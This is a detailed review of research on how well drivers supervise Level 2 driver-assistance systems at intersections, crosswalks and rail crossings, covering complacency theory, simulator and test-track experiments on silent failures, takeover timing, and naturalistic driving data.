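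At a passive crossing, the driver gets no warning except the sight or sound of the train. A car starting from the stop line needs about 5.5 seconds to react, set off and clear a single track, and in that time a train at 60 mph travels nearly 150 metres. A driver who can't see at least that far along the rails can't know that it is safe to let the car proceed.

### Why drivers stop checking

These calculations assume that the driver is watching, which psychologists had reasons to doubt long before cars could steer themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial plants and aircraft, but the operator's job it describes is close to that of a Level 2 driver. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which includes checking that the automation works, even though they installed it because it does the job better than a person.

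Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to supervising automation. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. A city street gives the driver something new to look at every few seconds, and many trips are shorter than half an hour, so the finding is a better argument against supervising on an empty motorway than at a busy junction. But system errors, which the driver has to catch, can be just as rare in either place.

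Bainbridge's point about fast failures applies more directly. She argued that if something can go wrong within a few seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response is adequate. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. A pedestrian who steps out close to the car fits that description. A red light usually doesn't, because the driver can see it well in advance and prepare. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" rather than silently.

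Complacency differs from fading vigilance in that it can affect people who are busy and wide awake. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reports that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They attend to the work that seems to need them. Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't eliminate it.

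An intersection creates those conditions even for a driver who never touches a phone. While the driver watches a cyclist on the right or looks for a gap in the oncoming traffic, nobody may be checking whether the car is slowing. The same glance is less risky in manual driving because the driver's own foot controls the speed. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, an instruction such as "Do not become complacent" won't achieve much by itself.

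Drivers who decide for themselves what the car should do, then compare its behaviour with that decision, should be less prone to complacency, but this takes effort. Bainbridge described a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Drivers who follow the advice conscientiously may find supervision more tiring than driving, and would then probably supervise less or switch the system off.

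Periodically returning control to the person looks more promising. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reports that this reduced complacency in earlier experiments, and reproduces the effect in a computer simulation of human performance. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, partly to preserve skills. A driver could similarly drive some intersections by hand on every trip, though neither source tested that on the road.

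Better displays might also help. In slides hosted by NASA, the presenters argue that more automation brings greater benefits when it works but greater problems when it fails, and that showing people what the system is doing can reduce those problems. Tesla's display can't fully do this because it leaves some things out.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to the tradition that Bainbridge began, objects to treating variable human performance only as a liability, because few safety measures would work without people's ability to adapt. Drivers learn that their car handles a particular junction badly and get ready to brake there, which a formula with a fixed reaction time doesn't account for. This learning is a good reason to expect drivers to supervise errors that recur in the same place better than errors that could happen anywhere.

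### The arithmetic of rare failures

How often the car and driver fail together depends on two numbers:

incidents = system's failure rate × share of failures the driver misses

If the system fails at one intersection in 1,000 and the driver misses 1% of those failures, an uncorrected error happens once in 100,000 intersections. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable and the driver, now more complacent, misses 10%, the result is still one in 100,000. (These rates are invented, and an uncorrected error is not always a crash.)

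If one system fails at one in 1,000 intersections and another at one in 10,000, a driver who passes ten intersections a day would see the first fail about every 100 days and the second about every 1,000 days, or nearly three years. The driver with the more reliable system gets far less practice at overriding it and far more evidence that checking is pointless. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Tesla's training for new Dutch users, a video and a quiz, is modest by that standard.

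Complacency can cancel out improvements in the system only up to a point, because the worst a driver can do is miss every failure. Once the system fails less than once in 100,000 intersections, even a driver who never intervenes has fewer incidents than either pair in the example. The danger is greatest at intermediate reliability, when the system is good enough for the driver to trust it but not good enough to work without the driver.

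Even perfect attention cannot reduce the share of failures that drivers miss to zero, because some failures leave no time to respond. Suppose a driver overlooks 5% of failures and sees 20% of the rest too late. The driver then misses 24% in total, and a monitoring system that eliminated all inattention would only reduce that to 20%.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the driver is equally likely to miss any failure. Low sun can hide a signal from both the camera and the driver, so they fail together more often than the separate averages would suggest. But a complicated junction may confuse the system and make the driver more alert. Researchers can't calculate which effect is larger or what the two rates are. They have to measure the rates by watching people supervise real or simulated cars.

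Personal experience is poor evidence that supervision works. If an error goes uncorrected at one in 100,000 intersections, a driver who passes through ten a day would expect one every 27 years, and could honestly report that supervision works. A million such drivers would together have about 100 uncorrected errors a day.

### The cost of needless overrides

Overriding has drawbacks, so drivers can't brake at the slightest doubt. Suppose a driver is doubtful enough to override at 2% of intersections. If the system fails at one intersection in 1,000, about 20 overrides are needless for each one that is needed. If it fails at one in 10,000, about 200 are. As the system improves, drivers learn that their doubts are nearly always wrong, although the rare correct one matters as much as before.

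Most needless overrides cause only a slight delay and some discomfort. The serious risk is being hit from behind. Suppose the supervising driver makes an emergency stop from 25 mph with another car following 1.5 seconds behind, and both cars brake at 7 m/s². A following driver with the average reaction time of 1.3 seconds stops about 2 metres short of the car ahead. One who takes 2.2 seconds to react, as the slowest tenth of drivers do, hits the stationary car at about 23 mph.

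If the supervising driver brakes at 3 m/s² instead, that same slow follower stops with about 4 metres to spare. This favours overriding early, because only a driver who acts before the normal braking point can brake gently. Braking for no visible reason, such as on green or for an empty crosswalk, may also surprise a driver who is following closely, whereas braking for a red light surprises few people.

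At a rail crossing, a needless stop can be worse than a rear-end collision if it leaves the car on the tracks. Driving across manually, as in the routine for rail crossings, avoids that risk without sudden braking. Few drivers encounter enough crossings for the extra effort to matter.

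## What simulator and test-track experiments show

Researchers can make a car fail on purpose to estimate the share of failures that drivers miss. Wang and colleagues did this in a driving simulator, in the experiment closest to ordinary city driving. Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 silent failures in the results, or about 85%, and did nothing in the other 32.

### Six silent failures on city streets

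The 48 drivers were 23 to 42 years old and either owned a car with driver assistance or were familiar with such systems. After a practice drive with one silent failure, each drove a loop through a simulated city and encountered six more silent failures. Besides the blocked left turn and the pedestrian scenes, these included a parked car pulling out and a construction zone. Half drove in simulated daylight and half at night.

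The researchers tested whether a better display would help drivers notice that the system had missed something. They overlaid graphics on the view of the road, as a windscreen head-up display would, and gave each driver one of four versions.

| Display | What the driver saw | What could reveal a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | The road only | Only the road and the car's behaviour |
| Detected objects | Labelled boxes: yellow for signals and signs, blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles | A pedestrian or car without a box |
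| Planned path | A green line for the next 3 to 5 seconds of travel, with a shaded stopping margin | A line running through the hazard |
| Both | Boxes and line together | Either of these |

None of the displays had a detectable direct effect on whether drivers took over. Drivers who saw boxes rated their awareness of the situation higher than those who saw no graphics. Drivers who saw the planned path rated their trust in the system about 16 points higher, or 21 points higher if they also saw boxes, where ratings ran from 0 to 91. They gave these ratings just after the system had failed. Showing drivers what the car intends to do may therefore make them trust it more without making them better at catching its mistakes.

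The experiment had only 12 drivers per display, and Wang and colleagues put their chance of detecting a medium-sized effect at 43%, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. They also argue that the displays helped indirectly, because all three raised awareness and drivers with higher awareness took over more often. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had caught the failure. Someone who has just caught a failure will probably remember being more alert, and the researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

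Darkness and hidden hazards made much more difference than the display. At night, the odds of a takeover were about one-fifteenth of the daytime odds, and drivers acted 0.6 seconds later. If the hazard was in plain view from the start, the odds were about nine times as high as for a hidden one, and drivers acted a second earlier. (In their discussion, the researchers credit drivers with greater awareness at night, but the ratings in their own results are lower at night, which fits the takeovers better.)

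A takeover in this experiment didn't necessarily mean the driver would have avoided a collision. The simulator paused as soon as someone pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down or turned the wheel more than 10 degrees, then skipped ahead as if the danger had passed. On average, drivers acted 1.1 seconds before impact. To stop short of a stationary object, a driver who brakes at 7 m/s² has to start at least 0.8 seconds before reaching it at 25 mph, and at least 1.1 seconds before at 35 mph. The drivers' times varied widely, so some of the 186 takeovers would probably have come too late to stop the car before impact, although the driver might still have slowed it or steered clear.

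The 85% is therefore the share of failures that drivers responded to at all. They would probably have prevented a smaller share of collisions. The 85% is also somewhat uncertain, because 48 drivers and six events should have produced 288 encounters, not 218.

### Drivers who looked and didn't act

Drivers can miss a failure even while looking straight at the hazard. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports experiments on a Swedish test track with 76 drivers, all Volvo employees. Each supervised a car that steered and kept its distance almost flawlessly for half an hour while following another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The car in front then swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead, and the supervised car neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Because the group was small, the true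 rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

The researchers had told all 76 drivers to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary. Sixteen had read detailed written instructions. The other 60 had taken classroom training about a week earlier, with videos of what a supervising driver should do. The examples of when to step in included objects in the lane. The obstacle was also briefly visible on a curve about 11 seconds before the car reached it, until the car in front hid it again.

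Drivers who looked away too often or for too long received reminders to watch the road, and 30 of the 76 also had to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders did keep drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter still crashed. This doesn't prove that attention reminders are useless. All 76 drivers were subject to them, so nobody knows how many would have crashed without them. (Another 30 drivers took part without reminders, but their car braked for the obstacle by itself.)

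Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used videos of the same 76 drivers to time each step of their response. Those who crashed were generally later at every step, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel. The rule about hands did not affect when drivers responded, and crash rates were similar with and without it. More recent evidence is mixed. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, cite an experiment in which drivers reacted to silent failures faster with their hands on the wheel than off it.

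Nearly all of the drivers who crashed (95%) said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the object. About three-quarters either hadn't realised that they needed to act or had realised it too late. Pipkorn and colleagues report that only drivers with high trust in the system crashed. However, the drivers rated their trust after the event, and a driver who has just hit something may report high trust partly to explain the crash.

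Inattention also played a part. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had watched the road relatively little in the half hour before. They were looking in the right place just before the crash, but may have known less about what the car could and couldn't do.

A city driver can face much the same situation when the car in front changes lanes and reveals a queue at a red light. Today's city-street systems are probably better at detecting a stationary car than the 2016 prototype, which the researchers deliberately left unable to respond. The finding about drivers should still apply to any objects that a current system misses.

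Lee and colleagues tested drivers on a simulated city street and found a similar gap between seeing a hazard and acting on it. The 48 drivers, aged 25 to 63, wore eye-tracking glasses and travelled at 30 mph past parked vehicles, bus stops and zebra crossings. Each made two drives manually and two supervising a hands-off Level 2 system. The researchers told them the system couldn't detect or respond to any hazard. In each drive, one pedestrian crossed from the left and another from the right, and an oncoming car turned across the driver's path.

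Drivers first looked at these hazards about equally early whether they were driving or supervising, but they reacted later when supervising. The table gives the average time of the first braking or steering, measured from when the hazard materialised.

| Hazard | Driving manually | Supervising | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.6 s before | 0.4 s after | 1.0 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.0 s | 0.7 s after | 0.6 s |
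| Oncoming car turning across | 1.6 s before | 0.6 s before | 1.0 s |

People driving manually often reacted while a pedestrian was still approaching the road, whereas those supervising a driver-assistance system tended to wait until the danger was real. At 30 mph, a car travels about 13 metres in one second.

The difference was larger still when the danger never materialised, such as when a pedestrian walked towards the road but stopped half a metre from the edge. In the fitted statistical model, a typical driver had about a 42% chance of braking or steering for a pedestrian approaching from the right after dark when driving manually, but only 5% when supervising the system. At a crosswalk, this early precaution gives the driver time to respond if the person does step out.

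The experiment's design may have exaggerated the gap. The researchers asked drivers to keep the system on as much as possible, and braking switched it off, so drivers had a reason to avoid braking as a precaution. A Tesla owner with an "intervention-free streak" on the screen has a similar reason. The researchers also counted any steering movement above two degrees as a reaction, and some drivers in manual control may have moved the wheel that much just to stay in their lane. The design seems unlikely to account for the whole gap, but the delay in ordinary use could be shorter than a second.

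### Why slow failures catch people out

When a failure develops slowly, the driver has more time to respond but also takes longer to do so. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured this trade-off with 20 people in a simulator. Each completed 192 short trials on a bend at about 18 mph. In every trial, the car began to drift out of its lane, and the driver pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. Without a takeover, the car would have left the road in about two seconds with the most severe drift and in nearly 20 with the mildest.

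On average, the time drivers had left when they took over followed a simple rule, in seconds:

time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available

If the car would leave the road in two seconds, the average driver takes over with about 1.05 seconds to spare. If it would leave in four seconds, the margin is about 1.77 seconds. With two more seconds available, the driver reacts about 1.3 seconds later. Mole and colleagues cite a similar pattern in braking. When adaptive cruise control failed silently, drivers took longer to react to the less critical failures. For the same reason, drivers might respond late when a car slows for a red light, but not quite enough.

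In these conditions, people supervised very well. They always took over before the car reached the edge, and it left the road afterwards in only nine trials, or 0.25%. But they were expecting a failure every few seconds, with no traffic and nothing else to look at. In half the trials, they also had to listen for certain letters in a spoken sequence. The listening task shortened their margin by about 0.1 seconds, made their timing more variable and made their first steering correction about 12% smaller. The researchers' model predicts that when the car is two seconds from leaving the road, drivers fail to keep it on in 1.3% of cases without the listening task and 4.4% with it.

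Mole and colleagues treat a failure rate of about one in 100 as a lower bound, and show how easily it could rise. In their example, a car at 70 mph stops steering on a gentle motorway bend and would leave its lane in 2.7 seconds. By the rule above, the average driver takes over with 1.3 seconds left. In the model, anything under 0.5 seconds is too late, so the driver has 0.8 seconds to spare. Research on takeover requests suggests that people facing an unexpected takeover are about one second slower than people who have met one before. Adding that second eliminates the margin and raises the predicted rate of lane departures above 75%.

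That figure comes from adding a delay to a model, not from observations on a road. It still shows why a comfortable average can mislead when the time budget is short. Six years later, drivers in Wang and colleagues' simulator missed 15% of failures, which also suggests that one in 100 was optimistic for city hazards, although the tasks were very different.

About 61% of the variation in the model's predictions came from the same person responding differently from one trial to the next, and 35% came from differences between people. Selecting or training good supervisors would therefore leave much of the variation, and a driver who caught one error quickly may be slow to catch the next.

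### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

There is much more research on takeover requests, but most of it concerns Level 3. A 2019 meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases by Zhang and others found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, which Liang and colleagues cite in their review of 100 articles. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, most drivers take over relatively quickly but a minority take much longer, so a time budget based on the average is too short for the slowest drivers.

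Drivers are slower to take over on busy roads. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic. Dense traffic delayed older drivers by the same amount. The experiment was at 120 km/h (75 mph), but a driver at a crowded junction also has more to take in before acting.

Many experiments give distracted drivers seven seconds' notice to take over, which some researchers think is too little. Across ten studies, the recommended time budgets left drivers an average of six seconds beyond the 2.65 seconds they needed to take over. A silent failure gives drivers no notice. If a car traveling at 25 mph doesn't start braking for a red light when it should, it reaches the stop line in just under two seconds.

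Speed alone is not a reliable measure of a takeover, because people also respond quickly when they have too little time to respond well. In a 2013 experiment, drivers given five seconds to take over did so after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds took 2.9. Liang and colleagues conclude from this and later work that giving drivers little time tends to produce fast but poor takeovers, because drivers overreact. If the request comes very early, a driver who sees no reason for it may take it for a false alarm.

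Part of the explanation is that drivers find it much easier to put their hands on the wheel than to work out what to do next. The time they take to get ready to steer or brake hardly changes from one situation to another, but the time until their first deliberate action varies a lot because it includes understanding the situation. At an intersection, a driver who grabs the wheel in the middle of a turn may pull the car into the next lane.

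A bad takeover can score well even on a measure of safety such as time to collision. A driver can keep a long time to collision with the car in front by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable for the passengers and may surprise whoever is behind.

Researchers also define a takeover differently, so their times aren't directly comparable. Liang and colleagues measure the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which studies usually define as more than two degrees of steering or a tenth of the brake pedal's travel. Wang and colleagues required 10 degrees of steering. Other studies measure the time until the driver's hands reach the wheel.

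### Steering with the car or against it

When a car steers into the wrong lane, the driver may have to turn the wheel against the system. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compares two ways of handling this. In shared control, the driver and the system both apply force to the wheel continuously. In traded control, the system stops steering when the driver applies more than a light force, and gradually resumes once the driver has eased off for a second.

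Neither design copies a product on sale, but Ford's "collaborative" steering has something in common with shared control. Super Cruise, which resumes steering by itself after the driver has moved the car within its lane, is a little closer to traded control.

Twenty-four drivers in virtual-reality headsets overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h (31 mph) on a two-lane country road. Each made eight automated drives, four with each of two types of steering, and the car steered towards a motorcycle every time. The pedals didn't work, so the drivers could avoid it only by steering.

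Drivers reacted sooner, kept a longer minimum time to collision and needed less force on the wheel with shared control than with traded control, probably because they never stopped steering and only had to change what they were already doing. Some of the difference in reaction time may be due to how the researchers measured it. With shared control, they counted a reaction as soon as the driver's force opposed the system's, which could happen if the driver just held the wheel still. With traded control, the driver had to push hard enough to disengage the system. The minimum time to collision doesn't depend on how reactions were measured, so it is better evidence that shared control helped.

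Drivers disliked strong resistance from the wheel, and some felt that the car was taking control away from them. Several also found that readjusting after abrupt changes of control took effort. When drivers reacted later, they tended to report feeling more in control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The researchers present their results as preliminary because the participants were few, young and mostly from one university. For drivers using city-street systems, the results give some support to holding the wheel lightly while turning at a junction instead of waiting to grab it. They don't contradict the test-track finding that a hands-on rule made no difference. Drivers on the track mostly had to realise that the car wouldn't avoid an obstacle, which a hand on the wheel doesn't help them do. In the shared-control experiment, drivers could feel the car begin to turn the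 wrong way.

### How far the results apply to ordinary driving

In all five experiments, the car failed far more often than one that somebody would buy.

| Experiment | Drivers | Setting | How often the car failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole and colleagues | 20 | Simulated bend | In every 15-second trial | Car left the road in 0.25% of trials |
| Lee and colleagues | 48 | Simulated city street | Never responded to hazards, which came about once a minute | Reactions 0.6 to 1.0 s later than in manual driving |
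| *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* | 24 | Simulated country road | Once in each drive of under two minutes | Faster reactions with shared steering |
| Wang and colleagues | 48 | Simulated city | Six times in one loop | No takeover in 15% of recorded failures |
| *Automation Expectation Mismatch* | 76 | Test track | Once or twice in about 30 minutes | 28% hit the object |

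In the three experiments that give a failure rate for drivers, drivers failed more often when the car's failures were rarer. This pattern is consistent with complacency, but it could also be a coincidence because the tasks differed. The drivers on the bend had only one thing to watch for, while those on the test track had about three seconds to deal with an object they didn't expect to have to avoid.

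If the pattern is real, owners should do worse than any of these volunteers, most of whom met another failure within minutes.

Nobody can be hurt in a simulator, and the obstacles on the test track were soft. This lack of danger could bias the results the other way. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) tried to make a simulated motorway feel riskier by adding heavy rain and slight swerves, and by telling 40 drivers that half their payment depended on how well they drove (all were paid in full). Under these conditions, drivers trusted the system less, watched the road more and took manual control more often. The experiment used a Level 3 system, with videos available to watch, so the drivers had plenty of room to become more attentive. But it suggests that drivers who could be injured may supervise more carefully than those in a laboratory.

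Ebinger and colleagues also made the car swerve strongly out of its lane. Drivers watched the road more as soon as the failure began and less as soon as it ended. Their trust fell at once and then fully recovered. This suggests that one bad experience may not turn an owner into a careful supervisor, although a near miss with a real pedestrian is presumably harder to forget than a simulated swerve.

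Simulators may also distort reaction times. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. The drivers and situations differ, so the gap doesn't prove that simulators slow people down, but it is a reason not to treat any single figure as the human reaction time.

For these reasons, neither 15% nor 28% is a good estimate of the share of failures that owners miss. The figures are mainly useful for checking more optimistic assumptions. If a system failed at one intersection in 1,000 and its driver missed 15% of those failures, an error would go uncorrected about once in 6,700 intersections, or roughly every two years for someone who drives through ten a day. The rate could be lower if most real errors are easier to notice than the ones researchers stage, or higher if drivers are more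 complacent in daily use.

These experiments also leave out some of the errors that matter most on city streets. None staged a car failing to stop for a red light. In Wang and colleagues' signalled intersection, the pedestrian crossed against the red. Lee and colleagues came closest to testing crosswalks, but their pedestrians came out of side alleys, and the zebra crossings were only background. The experiments also didn't compare drivers who rested a foot over the brake with drivers who didn't, so the evidence for that part of the routine is still the timing calculations.

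None of the experiments included a rail crossing. They found that people can look at a hazard and still wait for the car to act, which probably applies to flashing lights and lowered gates too. But a driver at a crossing may also have to accelerate off the tracks, and none of the experiments tested that.

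## What recordings of ordinary driving and drivers' own accounts show

Drivers on real roads often take over from assistance systems, usually when nothing dangerous is happening. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 162 hours of driving by 150 volunteers, who had some form of assistance switched on for about 89 of those hours. The assistance disengaged 1,793 times, roughly once every three minutes of assisted driving, and drivers initiated 92.5% of these disengagements. Hardly any of them can have prevented a crash, because drivers don't come close to crashing that often.

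The recordings came from windscreen-mounted devices in the volunteers' own cars. The devices run openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, used similar recordings to build a larger collection, ADAS-TO, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. They count any moment when the assistance switches off as a takeover, whatever the cause. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the takeover to ten seconds after it. In about two-thirds of the clips, the carmaker's own system was in control and openpilot only recorded.

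They sorted the clips by what the driver was doing:

| Situation | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane or following another vehicle | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a red light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 16% |
| Unclear or unusual | 254 | 2% |

Turns and stops for traffic controls make up 44% of the collection, and Wang and Zhou left them out of their main analysis. They analysed 6,206 takeovers from the first group. They treat stopping at a red light as beyond the systems' capabilities, but a driver who brakes for one in a car with a city-street system might be correcting an error. The cars include four Tesla models, but Wang and Zhou don't report results for city-street systems separately.

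ADAS-TO therefore contains thousands of clips of people taking over to turn or stop, but no analysis of whether they did so in time. Other researchers can request the clips and could do that analysis. They would first need to check how the clips were sorted, because when reviewers relabelled 325 of them without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals for only 79%.

### Acting before the system disengages

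Most of the 6,206 takeovers involved braking or steering. In 65.6% of those, the driver began to brake or steer while the system was still on. This was typically only 0.08 seconds before the system switched off, during which a car at 25 mph travels less than a metre, so it is little evidence of foresight.

The result mostly reflects how the controls work, since pressing the brake usually switches the system off. In the other 34.4%, the driver braked or steered at the moment of disengagement or later, perhaps after pressing the cancel button or because the system had switched itself off. Neither figure measures how early drivers noticed a problem, which would require knowing when the problem first became visible.

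### Why the margin often shrinks after a takeover

Wang and Zhou's other main result looks more worrying. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

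This doesn't mean that the drivers responded badly. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second (22 mph), so the time to collision is three seconds. If the driver brakes at a steady 2 m/s² and the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, the car stops closing after five seconds, with 5 metres to spare. But the time to collision first falls to about 2.2 seconds, because the gap initially shrinks faster, in proportion, than the closing speed does. It rises only when:

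braking rate > (closing speed)² / gap

At the start of the example, keeping the time to collision from falling requires braking at more than 3.3 m/s², but half that is enough to prevent the collision. The time to collision can therefore fall even when the response is good.

People tend to take over when a gap is already shrinking, so the gap is likely to be smaller in the seconds after a takeover than in the seconds before it, whether the driver or the system is in control. Wang and Zhou say their recordings can't show what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

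The result shows that danger can continue well after the driver has acted. Wang and Zhou estimate that the typical driver needed about 2.1 seconds after disengagement to stop closing on the vehicle ahead, or to get the time to collision back to its earlier level. In about a quarter of cases, this took more than five seconds. A driver who brakes late for a red light has the same problem, except that the obstacle can't move away.

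Drivers also seem to notice when the car lets a gap close too quickly. Wang and Zhou fitted a formula to how people braked after taking over, then used it to predict how a human would have driven during the approach before the takeover. They applied it to 1,887 episodes in which the assisted car was closing on another vehicle, 308 of which led to a disengagement within three seconds. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car closed in faster than the formula predicted. Even when the time to collision was about 4.8 seconds instead of a predicted 5, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher.

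This fits the advice to decide what the car should do and then check that it does it. But the measure improved predictions of takeovers only slightly. A driver closing on another vehicle also sees it grow larger in the windscreen, whereas an empty stop line probably gives a weaker cue.

### Errors that leave no takeover

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers that involved a small safety margin, an unusual movement of the car or a strong response by the driver. The most common label was rapid closing on a vehicle ahead (43%). Vehicles cutting in accounted for 11%, and oncoming traffic for 4%. No label covered intersections, pedestrians or rail crossings. Some of the 749 takeovers may have involved one, but the review gives no evidence about how drivers handled them.

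In 97 of the rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or wrong in the recorded signals. These cases are the closest the review comes to finding silent failures on real roads. Wang and Zhou don't call them that because, without access to the carmakers' internal data, they can't tell whether the car's own system had missed the vehicle.

In 40% of the rapid-closing cases, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover, but the median driver's hardest braking in the next three seconds was only 3.3 m/s². 17% of drivers exceeded 5 m/s². The timing calculations for red lights mostly assumed 7 m/s². Some of these drivers presumably had no need to brake harder, but the figures are a reason not to count on drivers to brake at the maximum.

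A larger problem is that a collection of takeovers leaves out the failures that drivers missed altogether. If a car runs a red light while its driver is looking at a phone, the system may never disengage, in which case there is no clip. Researchers can't use ADAS-TO alone to estimate the share of failures that drivers miss, however many successful overrides it contains, because they would also need to count the misses.

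Researchers also can't easily tell which overrides prevented a crash. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) describes a study that classified the reasons for takeovers among 14 Cadillac drivers as strategic, manoeuvre or control. These labels can distinguish a driver leaving the planned route from one correcting the steering, but they don't show whether a crash would have happened without the takeover.

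Volunteers who install a recording device and share their driving data are also probably more interested in automation than most owners. They may supervise the system better because they know its limits, or worse because they like and trust it. In *BATON*, five drivers supplied 31% of the hours, while half of the 150 drivers contributed less than 25 minutes each. The habits of a few drivers can therefore strongly affect the totals.

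### Attention over weeks of use

Other researchers filmed drivers throughout their trips, including the long stretches when nobody took over. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* reports on 16 Tesla owners who used Autopilot, Tesla's basic Level 2 system, on free-flowing highways. Immediately after they switched it on, glances down and at the centre screen rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. Some drivers seem to relax before they have seen how well the system performs on that trip.

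*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) models where drivers looked before and after switching Autopilot off on 290 occasions. All were on highways and none was critical. The model is useful for describing normal habits, but it can't show how quickly the same people would notice a missed red light.

Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that when the system switched itself off, drivers' glances at the road became shorter, and drivers often looked back and forth between the road and the instrument display. The researchers suggest that drivers were looking for an explanation. That may do little harm on a straight highway, but a driver halfway through a left turn should steer before trying to find out why the system switched off.

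Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. The longer they used it, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. After a month, the volunteers were more than twice as likely to show these signs of inattention as at the start, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group.

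Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, reanalysed those ten drivers as group A and added two groups who drove after software updates. The table gives the share of time drivers spent on tasks such as using a phone or the car's screen, eating and grooming.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total Pilot Assist use, weeks 3–4 |
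|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 hour |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 hours |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 hours |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first two weeks, and more distracted with it in the last two. Group C was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the beginning.

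The last column is a reason for caution, because group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of Pilot Assist driving by the whole group. One driver eating a long snack could have changed it noticeably. The increase in group B was statistically significant, with odds about four times as high in the second half, but the plausible range was 1.2 to nearly 16 times. In group A, the increase in this combined measure could have been due to chance, although the increase in hands-off driving was significant.

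Group C provides much more data, but its members also drove more, and their training emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the other groups' training emphasised its limits. The published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that extensive driving on roads where the system works well may have led group C to become distracted sooner. If so, drivers cannot be relied on to stay attentive during their first few weeks with the system.

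Drivers can do some of these tasks, such as eating, while watching the road. But all the drivers knew cameras were recording them, so they may have behaved better than they would have unobserved.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 drivers new to Level 2 systems as they used a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers received 3,858 attention reminders on 1,233 trips. Over time they learned to respond faster, so fewer reminders escalated into stronger warnings. But they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, and triggered more first-stage reminders. Sixteen times, a driver ignored the warnings for so long that the car slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

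Drivers had apparently learned how long they could look away before the car reminded them to pay attention. These cars monitored attention only through force on the steering wheel, not with their cabin cameras. A car that has failed to detect a red light could reach the stop line in the few seconds before a reminder, though a gap that short may seem safe on a highway.

Reagan and colleagues analysed only driving on highways and similar roads without ordinary junctions, and the two Autopilot glance studies were also on highways. City drivers have more to look at and more reason to keep looking, but they may also bring their highway habits to city streets. None of these studies measured which effect is stronger at intersections, crosswalks or rail crossings.

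In *BATON*, models that used video of the road and the driver, along with data from the car, did little better than chance at predicting a takeover before the driver touched the controls. Better cameras therefore wouldn't necessarily show who is ready to intervene.

### What drivers say about taking over

Drivers' own accounts cover intersections, crosswalks and rail crossings. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) asked 103 Tesla users in North America whether and why they switched off their driver-assistance system. Of those interviewed, 82% had FSD Beta, the earlier test version of today's city-street system.

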